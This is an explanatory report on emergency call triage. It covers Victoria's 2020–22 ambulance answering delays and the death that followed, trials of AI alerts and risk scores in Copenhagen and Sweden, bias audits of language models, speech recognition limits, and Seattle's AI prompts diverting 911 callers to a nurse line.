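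### New Zealand: a menu for busy periods

In 2017, New Zealand had a much simpler routing problem. When its emergency lines were under heavy load, a recorded menu switched on and sent some people who needed an ambulance to fire call-takers. The load at which such a menu starts is a capacity setting, like the overflow threshold in the previous section. A fire call-taker who hears about chest pain knows immediately that the call was misrouted, but can only transfer it. Preventing more misrouted calls requires changing the menu or the load that triggers it, and call-takers can't make those changes themselves. The menu also makes misrouting most likely when fire call-takers are busy, so each transfer uses time that the centre is already short of.

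### Victoria: an accurate forecast and too few call-takers

When someone in the Australian state of Victoria rings 000 in an emergency, the phone company Telstra answers, asks which service they need, and transfers the call to the state's dispatch centre, which was then the Emergency Services Telecommunications Authority (ESTA). Only ESTA's ambulance call-takers could take a request for an ambulance, and very few of its police and fire call-takers had the training to help, even if they were free. ESTA had to answer 90% of emergency ambulance calls within five seconds each month. It met that target from January 2016 to November 2020 and then missed it every month until August 2022.

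ESTA set the number of ambulance call-takers, within a budget that depended on the state government. The state's Inspector-General for Emergency Management (IGEM), an independent monitor, examined the failure in its *Review of Victoria's emergency ambulance call answer performance* (2022). The coroner Catherine Fitzgerald looked more closely at who knew what in *Inquest into the Death of Nick Panagiotopoulos* (2026), drawing on that review and on evidence from Telstra, IGEM and ESTA's successor.

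Early in the pandemic, ESTA calculated that either 10% more calls or 10% fewer staff would put it below its target. In January 2021 it had both, with calls up 11.6% on the previous reporting period and 11.5% of call-taking staff absent. Its forecasts of monthly call volume were consistently close to or above the actual volume.

The forecasting failed twice. In mid-2020, ESTA predicted that it would just meet its target in the first half of 2021. Ambulance Victoria objected that the plan didn't explain the expected decline or how ESTA would respond, but ESTA approved it unchanged. ESTA also didn't foresee the size of the October 2021 surge until mid-September. Nicole Ashworth, chief operating officer of ESTA's successor, told the inquest that no emergency service could have predicted the details. Fitzgerald accepted that the surge was unprecedented but not that it excused the shortage. An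 IGEM witness had told her that ESTA needed money for more staff even under its lowest forecast.

ESTA's funding had been precarious since at least 2015, and it relied on top-ups from each year's state budget. It could have made an urgent funding request in early 2020 but didn't, and Fitzgerald could not establish why. When it did ask for money, it used the annual budget process, and the delays accumulated.

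| Month | Ambulance calls answered within 5 seconds | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 88% | ESTA disbands its COVID-19 crisis team and asks for 43 more staff in the next budget |
| March 2021 | 84% | ESTA's chief executive warns state officials that rising demand is slowing its answers |
| May 2021 | 75% | The government approves the 43 posts |
| September 2021 | 68% | The money has come through, but no new call-takers have started |
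| October 2021 | 47% | ESTA asks for emergency help |
| January 2022 | 39% | Thousands of callers a month are waiting more than a minute |
| August 2022 | At least 90% | ESTA meets its target again |

New South Wales and Queensland had similar forecasts and recruited in 2020. New South Wales deliberately overspent on staff at first to avoid exhausting them later. Neither state's answering times deteriorated as badly as Victoria's, although their ten-second targets were looser. Queensland has a smaller population than Victoria but took more ambulance calls. The comparison is rough, but it is good evidence that not recruiting early made Victoria's delays much worse than the pandemic alone would have. Victoria eventually committed $333 million over five years and planned to hire 400 staff across all its emergency lines.

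### One death, and the figure of 33

Nick Panagiotopoulos, 47, was having a heart attack when he rang 000 from his home in Melbourne at 12:34 p.m. on 16 October 2021. Telstra answered within eight seconds and tried to transfer him to ESTA. He waited more than four minutes before the call disconnected, and he probably went into cardiac arrest around then. His wife, Belinda, reached him within a minute or two. She and others were left on hold, with nobody to tell them how to do chest compressions. Across five calls to 000, it took more than 16 minutes to reach an ambulance call-taker.

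There was no shortage of ambulances. Once ESTA answered the call, it dispatched a crew within a minute and a half, and the first help arrived within four minutes of dispatch. A cardiologist told the inquest that the patient's chance of survival would have been over 90% if responders had arrived before his cardiac arrest.

ESTA received 85% of the calls it had forecast for that day, but during the first quarter-hour of the emergency it had only 57.5% of the call-takers that the forecast required. If calls in that quarter-hour were also at 85% of the forecast, each call-taker had nearly 50% more calls to handle than planned. The average wait was about five minutes.

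The queue also had a software fault that caused some calls to be answered out of order. ESTA answered a call made at 12:45 while a relative's call about the same emergency, made at 12:38, was still waiting. Nobody knew about the fault at the time, and with so many people waiting, one more long delay would have looked normal. ESTA later found the fault and corrected it in March 2022.

Fitzgerald concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the delay had contributed to his death and that the death was preventable. She also found that the delay would probably not have happened if ESTA had had enough staff.

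IGEM's review identified 40 "potential adverse events", in which 33 patients died. Many of the 40 involved delays in answering or dispatch, but HealthTimes' *Vic's triple-zero review recommendations* describes the group as associated with "call answer delays or other issues", so some may not have involved a slow answer. IGEM left it to the Coroners Court to decide whether a delay had contributed to any death.

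Some reporting missed that distinction. SBS News' *Daniel Andrews offers personal apology after damning report finds 33 Victorians died* attributed the deaths to the delays in its headline. In fact, 33 people died in cases that IGEM thought worth examining, and a coroner has since found that delay contributed to one death in the same period. Some of the other deaths may well have been preventable too, but some patients would have died however quickly ESTA had answered, because many people do not survive cardiac arrest.

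ESTA's chief executive resigned six days after Panagiotopoulos died. The state's premier later apologised, and a new law replaced ESTA with Triple Zero Victoria, which has the same job and stricter reporting duties. Fitzgerald found that ESTA had failed to perform its statutory function properly and described the crisis as a failure of the wider emergency sector. She did not assess any individual's performance or investigate what ministers had known when they made funding decisions. IGEM found no fault with the call-takers and dispatchers. The public record therefore does not show who at ESTA decided not to ask for money.

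### Who had the information, and who had the authority?

| Case | Who could see the effects | Who could change the setting | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 1972 | Firefighters and residents | Fire chief and mayor | Years, if at all |
| London, 1992 | Crews and control-room staff | The service's managers | 9 days, until the return to paper |
| US outage, 2014 | Phone companies and some dispatch centres | Intrado | 6 hours |
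| Victoria, 2020–2022 | Callers, call-takers, ESTA's managers and IGEM | ESTA, with government money | 20 months |

In the 2014 outage, better information would have solved most of the problem. Intrado's staff had a working backup in Miami and the authority to switch to it, and they had no reason to hesitate once they understood the fault. A correctly ranked alarm could have saved them about five hours. London's board also had the authority to act, but it relied on managers who told it the system was ready.

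More information would have helped Victoria much less. ESTA already measured its answering times continuously, and IGEM monitored them. Yet in April 2021, five months into the decline, IGEM told ESTA that its performance "remains very high". IGEM first contacted the minister about the delays, outside its regular reports, on 8 October 2021. Fitzgerald suggested that ESTA may have misunderstood IGEM's role. IGEM saw itself as providing assurance, and its witness told the inquest that IGEM would do nothing differently if the same thing happened again. Fitzgerald recommended that the minister consider reviewing whether this kind of monitoring protects people.

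The people on shift could do very little. ESTA could change rosters, offer overtime and call in off-duty staff, but by September its workforce was exhausted and more people were taking unplanned leave. At times, ESTA turned off the display that showed call-takers how many calls were waiting, which was reasonable because the number distressed them and they couldn't do anything about it.

Warnings also have to come earlier when corrections take longer. Intrado needed minutes to switch facilities, so an alarm at midnight would have been soon enough. ESTA needed about six months to get new call-takers working proficiently, so they had to start training by about April 2021 to help in October. In April, ESTA was still answering more than 80% of calls on time. It had missed the five-second target for only four months, and the request for 43 staff was still pending before the May budget.

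## How often is automated triage wrong, and do dispatchers catch it?

There is little evidence on how often dispatchers notice that a recommended priority is wrong. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since January 2021, only two of them randomised trials. In one, alerts about possible cardiac arrests made no clear difference to how often dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised them. In the other, Swedish dispatchers followed a risk score about four times out of five and probably made slightly better choices because of it.

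Dispatchers can err by ignoring good advice or by accepting bad advice (automation bias). A study designed to measure one of these errors may be unable to detect the other.

### Copenhagen: alerts for cardiac arrest

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports an early trial in Copenhagen, using calls made between September 2018 and December 2019. It tested a statistical model that analyzed calls to 112, the Danish emergency number. Every second, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the estimate passed a fixed threshold, the system could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

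The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. They could ignore an alert, but if they acted on it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

The system randomised only the calls that the model flagged. It showed dispatchers the alert for about half of them and only recorded it for the rest. The researchers then checked each call against the national cardiac arrest registry and excluded false alerts, repeat calls and calls where someone had already started CPR. This left 654 confirmed arrests out of 5,242 randomised calls.

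Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the model's alert came about 20 seconds earlier.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. By a standard approximation, its result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a 10-point gain, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so a gain that large was impossible.

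The model caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, and dispatchers caught 77.5%. The dispatchers' figure is lower here than in the trial because it includes arrests the model never flagged, many of which were also hard for people to recognise.

The 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with an alert on the screen are direct evidence that dispatchers sometimes ignore correct alerts. The main comparison excluded false alerts, so it can't show whether they led any dispatcher to make the opposite mistake and treat a fainting fit as a cardiac arrest.

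### Why most of the alerts were false

Cardiac arrest is so rare that only 17.8% of the model's alerts were right, even though it correctly left alone 97.4% of calls without an arrest. The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were arrests and 167,939 were not:

$$\text{true alerts} = 0.850 \times 1{,}110 \approx 944 \qquad \text{false alerts} = 0.026 \times 167{,}939 \approx 4{,}366$$

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{944}{944 + 4{,}366} \approx 17.8\%$$

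These rates imply about 5,310 alerts, but the paper reports 5,847 flagged calls. The difference may come from flagged calls that were ineligible for the trial. If all the extra alerts were false, the positive predictive value would be about 16%.

When dispatchers suspected an arrest themselves, they were right 55.8% of the time, so they had some reason to trust their own judgement over the alert. Across both groups, they missed 54 arrests that the model had flagged. Acting on every alert would have caught those 54 but sent ambulances to 1,519 more false alarms, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

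Heeding every alert might still have been worthwhile, because it would have increased total dispatches by only 2.7% and a patient in cardiac arrest needs CPR within minutes. But when dispatchers dismissed an alert, they were usually right, and the 54 missed arrests don't show that they were careless.

Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no study has established why dispatchers ignored the alerts. She thinks plausible reasons are poor training, lack of trust, the number of false alerts and the model's inability to provide explanations. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have given dispatchers more training.

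The trial's server was also too small, so the model processed only 74.7% of the 226,130 incoming calls. The researchers found that the downtime affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally. If so, the installed system could have caught only about 64% of all arrests, fewer than dispatchers caught by themselves. During a call, dispatchers could not easily tell whether the server was overloaded or the model had detected no arrest, because the screen showed no alert in either case.

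Providers can report a much higher PPV by testing a model on a sample with many true cases. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested a model in Bergen, Norway. The model combines the call transcript with the patient's hospital and prescription records. In their sample, 23% of the patients had had a stroke. The share among all calls to the centre is probably about 1%, since it receives 56,000 calls a year and the region has roughly 650 strokes. The last row of the table applies the model's published sensitivity and specificity to that 1% share.

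| Who or what raised the suspicion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of calls with the condition | Suspicions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen dispatchers, cardiac arrest | 77.5% | 99.6% | 0.7% | 55.8% |
| Copenhagen model, cardiac arrest | 85.0% | 97.4% | 0.7% | 17.8% |
| Bergen model, stroke, study sample | 80.6% | 79.6% | 23% | 54.1% |
| Bergen model, stroke, realistic share | 80.6% | 79.6% | 1% | 4% |

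The researchers warn that their sample may inflate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. They also hadn't yet tuned the alert threshold. For comparison, they cite a Danish stroke model tested on more than 340,000 incidents, which caught 63.0% of strokes and had a PPV of 24.9%.

### Sweden: who gets the next ambulance?

In the second trial, MADLAD, Spangler and colleagues tested advice on a different decision, the one made when at least two patients needed an ambulance and only one ambulance was free. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance without lights and sirens. The trial ran in one Swedish region from February 2021 to December 2024, and a second region joined in June 2024.

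When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. The server then showed or withheld the result at random. If the result was shown, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was fairly high and in orange if it wasn't. The dispatcher could choose a different patient, and discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

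The model was a conventional statistical one, trained on answers to the question protocol, words in the nurses' notes, and details such as age and time of day. The researchers judged each choice by the patients' National Early Warning Scores (NEWS), which combine vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or if the patients' scores were tied.

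In the 1,245 situations analysed, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the score and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the score nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63 (p = 0.047).

That result is fragile. The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because one researcher needed the study for a doctoral thesis. They also filled in missing vital signs with statistical estimates, and report that changing the random seed for those estimates could change whether the result was statistically significant.

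The researchers excluded about a third of the 1,845 situations they had randomised. In 250 cases, a patient declined to take part after receiving a letter about the study. In almost all of another 350, the dispatcher had run a new comparison involving the same patients before sending an ambulance. The server had first assigned 200 of these 350 to the group without the score, more than chance would explain. Some dispatchers may have pressed the button again in the hope of seeing the score. The patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, so the exclusions probably didn't bias the result much.

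The team also retrained the model twice, once in 2021 because its performance seemed to be declining and again when the second region joined. A centre that installs a model and never checks or updates it may therefore get worse results than the trial did.

### What happened when Swedish dispatchers disagreed with the score

Dispatchers who could see the score sent the ambulance to the patient it marked in 80.9% of situations. Those who couldn't see it chose the same patient as the model 54.0% of the time, so seeing the score changed a lot of decisions. By the NEWS measure, 68.3% of the choices made with the score visible were correct, compared with 72.2% if dispatchers had always followed it, so their overrides made the choices worse on average.

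These percentages also limit how many of the model's mistakes the dispatchers can have caught. Let $r$ be the share of situations in which an override corrected a wrong recommendation, and $s$ the share in which it spoiled a correct one. Dispatchers overrode the score 19.1% of the time, for a net loss of 3.9 points:

$$r + s \le 19.1 \qquad s - r = 3.9 \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad r \le 7.6$$

The model marked the wrong patient in 27.8% of situations. Dispatchers corrected the error in at most 7.6% of all situations, or about 27% of the model's mistakes. The real share may be much lower.

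The overrides may still have been reasonable. A patient in severe pain can have nearly normal vital signs, and a dispatcher who sent the ambulance to that patient first would count as wrong. The trial also measured only whether the ambulance went to the sicker patient first, not whether anyone recovered better as a result.

The colour coding didn't help dispatchers decide when to override. They followed the score about equally often in high-confidence cases (81.7%) and low-confidence ones (80.3%), although the marked patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of the former and 67.4% of the latter.

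With the score, the median time from comparison to dispatch fell from 202 seconds to 96. The score may have helped people settle difficult choices sooner, or they may have checked less carefully. The researchers treat the drop as a gain in speed, but the timings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Differences in the advice may explain why Swedish dispatchers mostly followed their tool while those in Copenhagen got so little from theirs. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice, and following it didn't require an extra ambulance. In Copenhagen the alerts were unrequested and mostly false, and acting on one could commit two vehicles. The trials took place in different countries and years, so other explanations are possible, but dispatchers probably respond to how reliable the advice is and how many ambulances following it requires, as well as to whether it came from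 a machine.

### Deliberately biased advice

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested how people respond to deliberately bad advice in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight written summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

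The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American and whether the summary said he was Muslim. One group of participants got no advice. The others got advice from either an unbiased version of the language model GPT-2 or a version trained to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to make the model consistently biased. Some participants got the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others got only a flag for risk of violence.

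Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a clear bias. The table shows how the biased advice affected them, as odds ratios for calling the police with 95% confidence intervals.

| Participants and form of biased advice | African-American compared with white | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, instruction | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
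| Clinicians, flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, instruction | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
| Non-experts, flag | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

An odds ratio of 1.54 implies that a clinician who would call the police for 30% of white men would call them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations. Clinical experience did little or nothing to prevent this disparity.

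Adam and colleagues conclude that a flag leaves people room to correct the model's mistakes, but their data also fit a simpler explanation, that people mostly ignored the flags. Non-experts showed no clear response to flags from either the biased or the unbiased model. Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags (odds ratio 1.57) but not to the biased model's (0.87). This suggests some discernment, but the confidence intervals overlap and each group had only about 80 clinicians. Rewording a recommendation as a flag may therefore weaken the effect of good advice as well as bad.

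When the advice was phrased as an instruction, clinicians followed the biased model about as much as the unbiased one (odds ratios of 2.82 and 2.74). This is the most direct evidence so far that people accept bad advice in an emergency setting. But the participants weren't working dispatchers and had no distressed caller to listen to, so the result may not fully apply to dispatch rooms. The summaries also stated race and religion outright, which may have made participants more wary than a name or an accent would.

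### How accurate is triage without AI?

An AI tool's error rate means little unless we know how often people and fixed-rule software get the same calls wrong. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) compared the priorities that a widely used question protocol assigned to calls with what paramedics found on arrival. For falls, back pain, abdominal pain and psychiatric problems, paramedics judged more than 90% of the calls coded urgent to be non-urgent. Under-triage was worst for heart problems, diabetic problems, overdoses and allergic reactions, where more than 10% of the calls coded non-urgent turned out to be urgent.

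The protocol's owners dispute the over-triage figures. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, object that the study combined three priority levels into one "urgent" group, and argue that a patient can present a real risk on the phone yet prove stable when a paramedic examines them. They have an interest in defending their protocol, but their second point is fair. A dispatcher has to act on the risk as it appears during the call, so a reassuring examination later doesn't prove that the priority was wrong. The objection does much less to explain the under-triage, where patients turned out to be sicker than their code suggested.

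Potential under-triage also varies greatly with who does the triage. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, a study of telephone triage in England, looked at patients whom clinicians using software had assessed as low urgency. It counted a case as potential under-triage if the patient later needed very urgent hospital care or was admitted within 24 hours. The odds of needing very urgent care were about seven times as high at one service as at another, and the odds of admission were nearly six times as high. The odds varied even more between individual clinicians. Admission was also more likely after very short calls and calls between midnight and 6 a.m.

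It is hard to measure how often dispatch staff suspect a stroke. Iversen and colleagues report that the Bergen centre's sensitivity was 63.4% when they counted only the codes staff had selected, and 76.8% with a revised method designed to capture suspicions the codes had missed. The same AI model would look considerably better against the first figure than against the second. For this reason, the researchers postponed comparing their own model with staff, so its added value is still unknown.

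Dispatchers are also poorly placed to learn from their mistakes, because they can't tell whether an override was right if they never hear the diagnosis. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) found that dispatchers had no feedback system for checking their assessments. Heavy workloads and strict answering times also left them less opportunity to ask for advice when they were unsure.

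### Language models

Research on language models is at an earlier stage. Lee and colleagues found only two studies that used one as the main model, and neither was a randomised trial. The wider evidence they reviewed was also weak, because none of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent outside data or checked whether its stated probabilities matched actual outcomes. The review excluded preprints, so it missed some of the newest work.

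Language models send too many people to emergency care. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave models brief notes like those a telephone triage nurse uses. When asked directly what the patient needed, the models over-triaged up to 44% of cases in the full dataset and up to 50% in one subset. The researchers then had a model choose the relevant nursing guideline and answer its questions, so that the guideline determined the result. This cut over-triage in the subset to 2% at most, while under-triage stayed low. An investigator can also trace a wrong result to a particular answer, as with the older question protocols. The system still needs an independent test, because the lead author works for Vstorm, which developed it, and the tests used written notes instead of live calls.

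A smaller test, *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, found accuracy of 70% to 80% for three AI tools, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. None sent a high-risk patient home without urgent evaluation. ChatGPT over-triaged 15% of cases and under-triaged 5%. Over-triage could tie up ambulances at a dispatch centre that is short of them.

The largest test took place in a hospital, where staff can examine the patient during triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' urgency ratings with those physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' rating in 61.7% of cases. The physicians may have been wrong in some of the other cases, and both models are now more than a year old.

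In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 invented written cases. Some cases were borderline or contained misleading cues, but real callers rarely describe their symptoms in such an orderly way, so a test like this can't show how the models would handle live calls.

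*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one language model as the dispatcher and another as the caller. Four physicians judged that the dispatcher model had contacted the right other services in 94% of 100 simulated conversations. The researchers present the system as a way to test protocols, which seems sensible. Real callers may leave out the key symptom or hang up halfway through, and a simulation can't show how often the model would fail with them.

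### Bias in ambiguous calls

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a caller's description of a person changed the priority that language models gave a police call. They wrote 15 pairs of transcripts in English and Mandarin. In some pairs, only one version mentioned that a suspect was Black or described Islamic dress. Other pairs changed a man to a woman. Eleven models assigned each call one of five priority levels, producing 19,800 results.

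The descriptions made almost no difference for violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, where the average shift was 0.015 levels. For ambiguous calls, such as loitering or an abandoned bag, the average shift was 0.207 levels, equivalent to about one call in five moving a whole level. All shifts of half a level or more were in ambiguous calls.

The bias sometimes went in the opposite direction from what a stereotype would suggest. When a man left a bag at a subway station, signs that he was Muslim usually raised the priority. When a man stood near a monument with a backpack, similar signs lowered the average priority, mainly because of large shifts in a few models. When a caller reported being followed home, describing the follower as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 levels in English, so a caller who included that detail could wait longer for police.

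A dispatcher would struggle to catch this kind of error because she hears only one version of the call, and a middling priority for a man loitering near a monument looks reasonable by itself. The bias shows up only when someone compares many calls or runs paired tests like these. Dispatchers are also less accurate on such calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress but only 83% of other incidents.

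The audit tested how models respond to a changed description. It included no human dispatchers, so it can't show whether they would have accepted the biased priorities. Together with Adam and colleagues' experiment, though, it gives reason for concern, because the models were most biased on ambiguous calls, where a dispatcher has the least evidence for overruling them.

Across all the tests, DeepSeek V3.2 showed about eight times as much bias as Llama 4 Maverick, and gender bias was roughly twice as large in Mandarin as in English. A centre therefore can't assume that results from testing one model in English apply to another model or to Mandarin-speaking callers.

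### Callers whom the software misunderstands

Any tool that works from a transcript depends on accurate speech recognition. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Some recent results for non-native speakers are good. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) tested five systems on speakers with six different first languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese. On a closely related measure, the best systems had error rates of about 5% for sentences read aloud and 6% for spontaneous stories.

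Those were research recordings. Emergency calls are harder to transcribe because callers may be shouting or crying, with a television or traffic in the background. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposed triage system for Caribbean-accented emergency calls, cites a study of Jamaican Patois in which further training on local speech cut the word error rate from 89% to 30%. The rate for standard English is typically below 5%. Patois is an extreme case, since many linguists consider it a separate language. *TRIDENT* also argues that people under stress revert to broader forms of their dialect, so software trained on broadcast speech may be least accurate with the most frightened callers.

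An average error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most for triage, since a transcript with 95% of its words right can still have the wrong street. *Beyond WER* (2026) points out that few studies of accented speech measure whether software correctly transcribes names and other key words.

Speech recognition also struggles with short answers. According to the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, Google and Amazon systems misrecognised sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. An emergency caller may answer "Is he breathing?" with only one of these sounds.

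There is also some evidence of racial differences. *Decoding disparities* compared two Amazon systems on recordings of Black and white patients talking to home-care nurses. Both made more errors with filler words such as "um" when the patient was Black. A missing "um" rarely affects triage, so this is weak evidence that Black callers would get worse priorities. But the study shows that performance can differ between groups even when everyone speaks English.

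For smaller languages, there may be too few calls to train a model. A study protocol for the Welsh ambulance service, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, describes a system for detecting cardiac arrest, made by the Danish company Corti and trained on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish. The service would also need it to understand Welsh, but few people report cardiac arrests in Welsh. The protocol says the developer must provide evidence that the system can handle those calls. In Copenhagen, according to Hildt, the model's Danish speech recognition had limitations with callers who spoke a dialect, had an accent or didn't speak Danish.

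A dispatcher who heard the caller can correct a wrong word in a transcript, if there is time to read it. A missing alert is much harder to notice when the software misinterpreted the caller's speech. Overall accuracy figures can also hide this problem. Suppose one caller in ten speaks in a way the Copenhagen model handles badly, and it detects only 60% of cardiac arrests in that group. If it detects about 88% among everyone else, its overall sensitivity is still about 85%.

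## What does Seattle's use of AI prompts on 911 calls show?

The Seattle Fire Department uses AI from the Danish company Corti to suggest when dispatchers should transfer a medical caller to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance. Dispatchers make the final choice, and the department says diversions rose 32% after the prompts began. Nobody outside the department can tell whether the extra diversions were safe, because the city doesn't track how long diverted callers wait for an ambulance and has published no results for the AI. The case is therefore weak evidence about the software's accuracy, but it is much better evidence that a city may know little about such a system even when a human makes every decision.

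### From checking old calls to prompting on live ones

The department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019, according to the Seattle Times investigation *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The agreement described a program that would "analyze voices, listen for intonation, filter background noises" and that needed real 911 calls to learn from. Corti says it doesn't own the Seattle data and isn't allowed to use it to train models for other customers.

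The department rebuilt its call-taking process with Corti's software at about the same time. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, told Beekman that the department first used the AI only to check completed calls. Reviewing one call by hand could take 30 to 40 minutes, according to Corti, so staff checked only a small share. The software could check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions in many more calls. A mistake at that stage might lead to an unfair review of a dispatcher, but it could not affect the emergency response because the ambulance had already gone.

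Lombard says live use began only in December 2023, but Corti's publicity suggests an earlier start. Its chief executive has written that AI had given Seattle's dispatch system "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019, and in a 2021 press release Corti described its platform as finding patterns in live calls and alerting staff. The company may have been describing what its product could do rather than what Seattle had switched on.

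Also in 2019, a city technology officer warned the department that using AI on medical calls would pose equity risks. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of Beekman's later story about her memo, says she knew of research on racial and gender bias in AI and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo covered accents and disabilities. She recommended several safeguards, including a plan to tell the public, but they "apparently went almost nowhere". NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary produced partly with AI tools, identifies her as a former chief privacy officer of the city.

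The department had about four years to act on the memo before the software could influence a live call. The risk she described depends on what the software does when it misjudges a voice. If it can't recognize what a caller with a strong accent is saying, it may show no prompt, and the dispatcher would handle the call as before. It would be worse if the software treated slow or flat speech as a sign of a minor problem, because some disabilities make people speak that way even in an emergency.

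### The nurse line and Pamela Hogan

In 2022 the department began transferring some 911 callers to a nurse line in Texas run by American Medical Response (AMR), a private company that handles most of Seattle's basic ambulance transports to hospital. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send the caller to a clinic by Uber, or order an ambulance.

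The department changed AMR's contract the same year. AMR had generally faced penalties when its ambulances missed the city's time limits, but the change exempted ambulances that nurses order from both the limits and the city's tracking. A caller can wait hours for an ambulance that a nurse has agreed they need, and the city has no record of the wait. AMR also has a conflict of interest, since it runs the nurse line and supplies the ambulances. The contract gives the company little financial reason to send these ambulances quickly, though there is no evidence that its nurses deliberately delay anyone.

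Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 about knee pain on 8 April 2022, according to The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026). A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance, though she called 911 back several times. AMR's contract allowed a wait that long. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026. The settlement did not establish whether a faster ambulance would have saved her.

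Hogan's call came 20 months before the live prompts began. The dispatcher may well have been using Corti's call-taking software, but no AI suggested diverting Hogan, so her case is evidence about the nurse line rather than the AI. It still matters to callers today because the exemption that applied to her ambulance also applies when a dispatcher diverts someone after a prompt.

### What the dispatcher sees

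Since December 2023, Corti's AI has analysed every medical 911 call in the city as it happens. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the software uses the caller's words, pace and tone. When the software classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can transfer the call or ignore the message, and Lombard says nobody is penalised for ignoring one.

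The department says it uses AI during live calls only for the nurse line, so the prompts always suggest something less than an immediate ambulance. A Seattle dispatcher who accepts a wrong prompt may therefore leave a seriously ill person waiting at home, whereas dispatchers who accepted a false alert in the Copenhagen trial of Corti's cardiac arrest model sent help that nobody needed. The Danish results can't be used to estimate how often Seattle patients are left waiting this way, because Seattle's prompts flag minor problems instead of cardiac arrests.

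The prompts also do little to stop a dispatcher from diverting the wrong person. At best, the dispatcher might notice that no prompt has appeared and reconsider.

Lowering the threshold for showing a prompt steers more callers away from ambulances on every shift, and a dispatcher can't tell from a single call whether the threshold is too low. Neither the department nor Corti appears to have published the threshold or named the person who sets it.

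### A 50% rise, or 32%

In a 2024 Corti press release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In late May 2026, a department spokesperson told Beekman that the real figure was 32%. Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols. The Next Web points out that nobody has independently verified either number.

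Even if the 32% figure is right, the prompts may not have caused the whole increase. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, so dispatchers may have been diverting more people to it anyway as they got used to it. The number of people calling with minor problems may have changed too.

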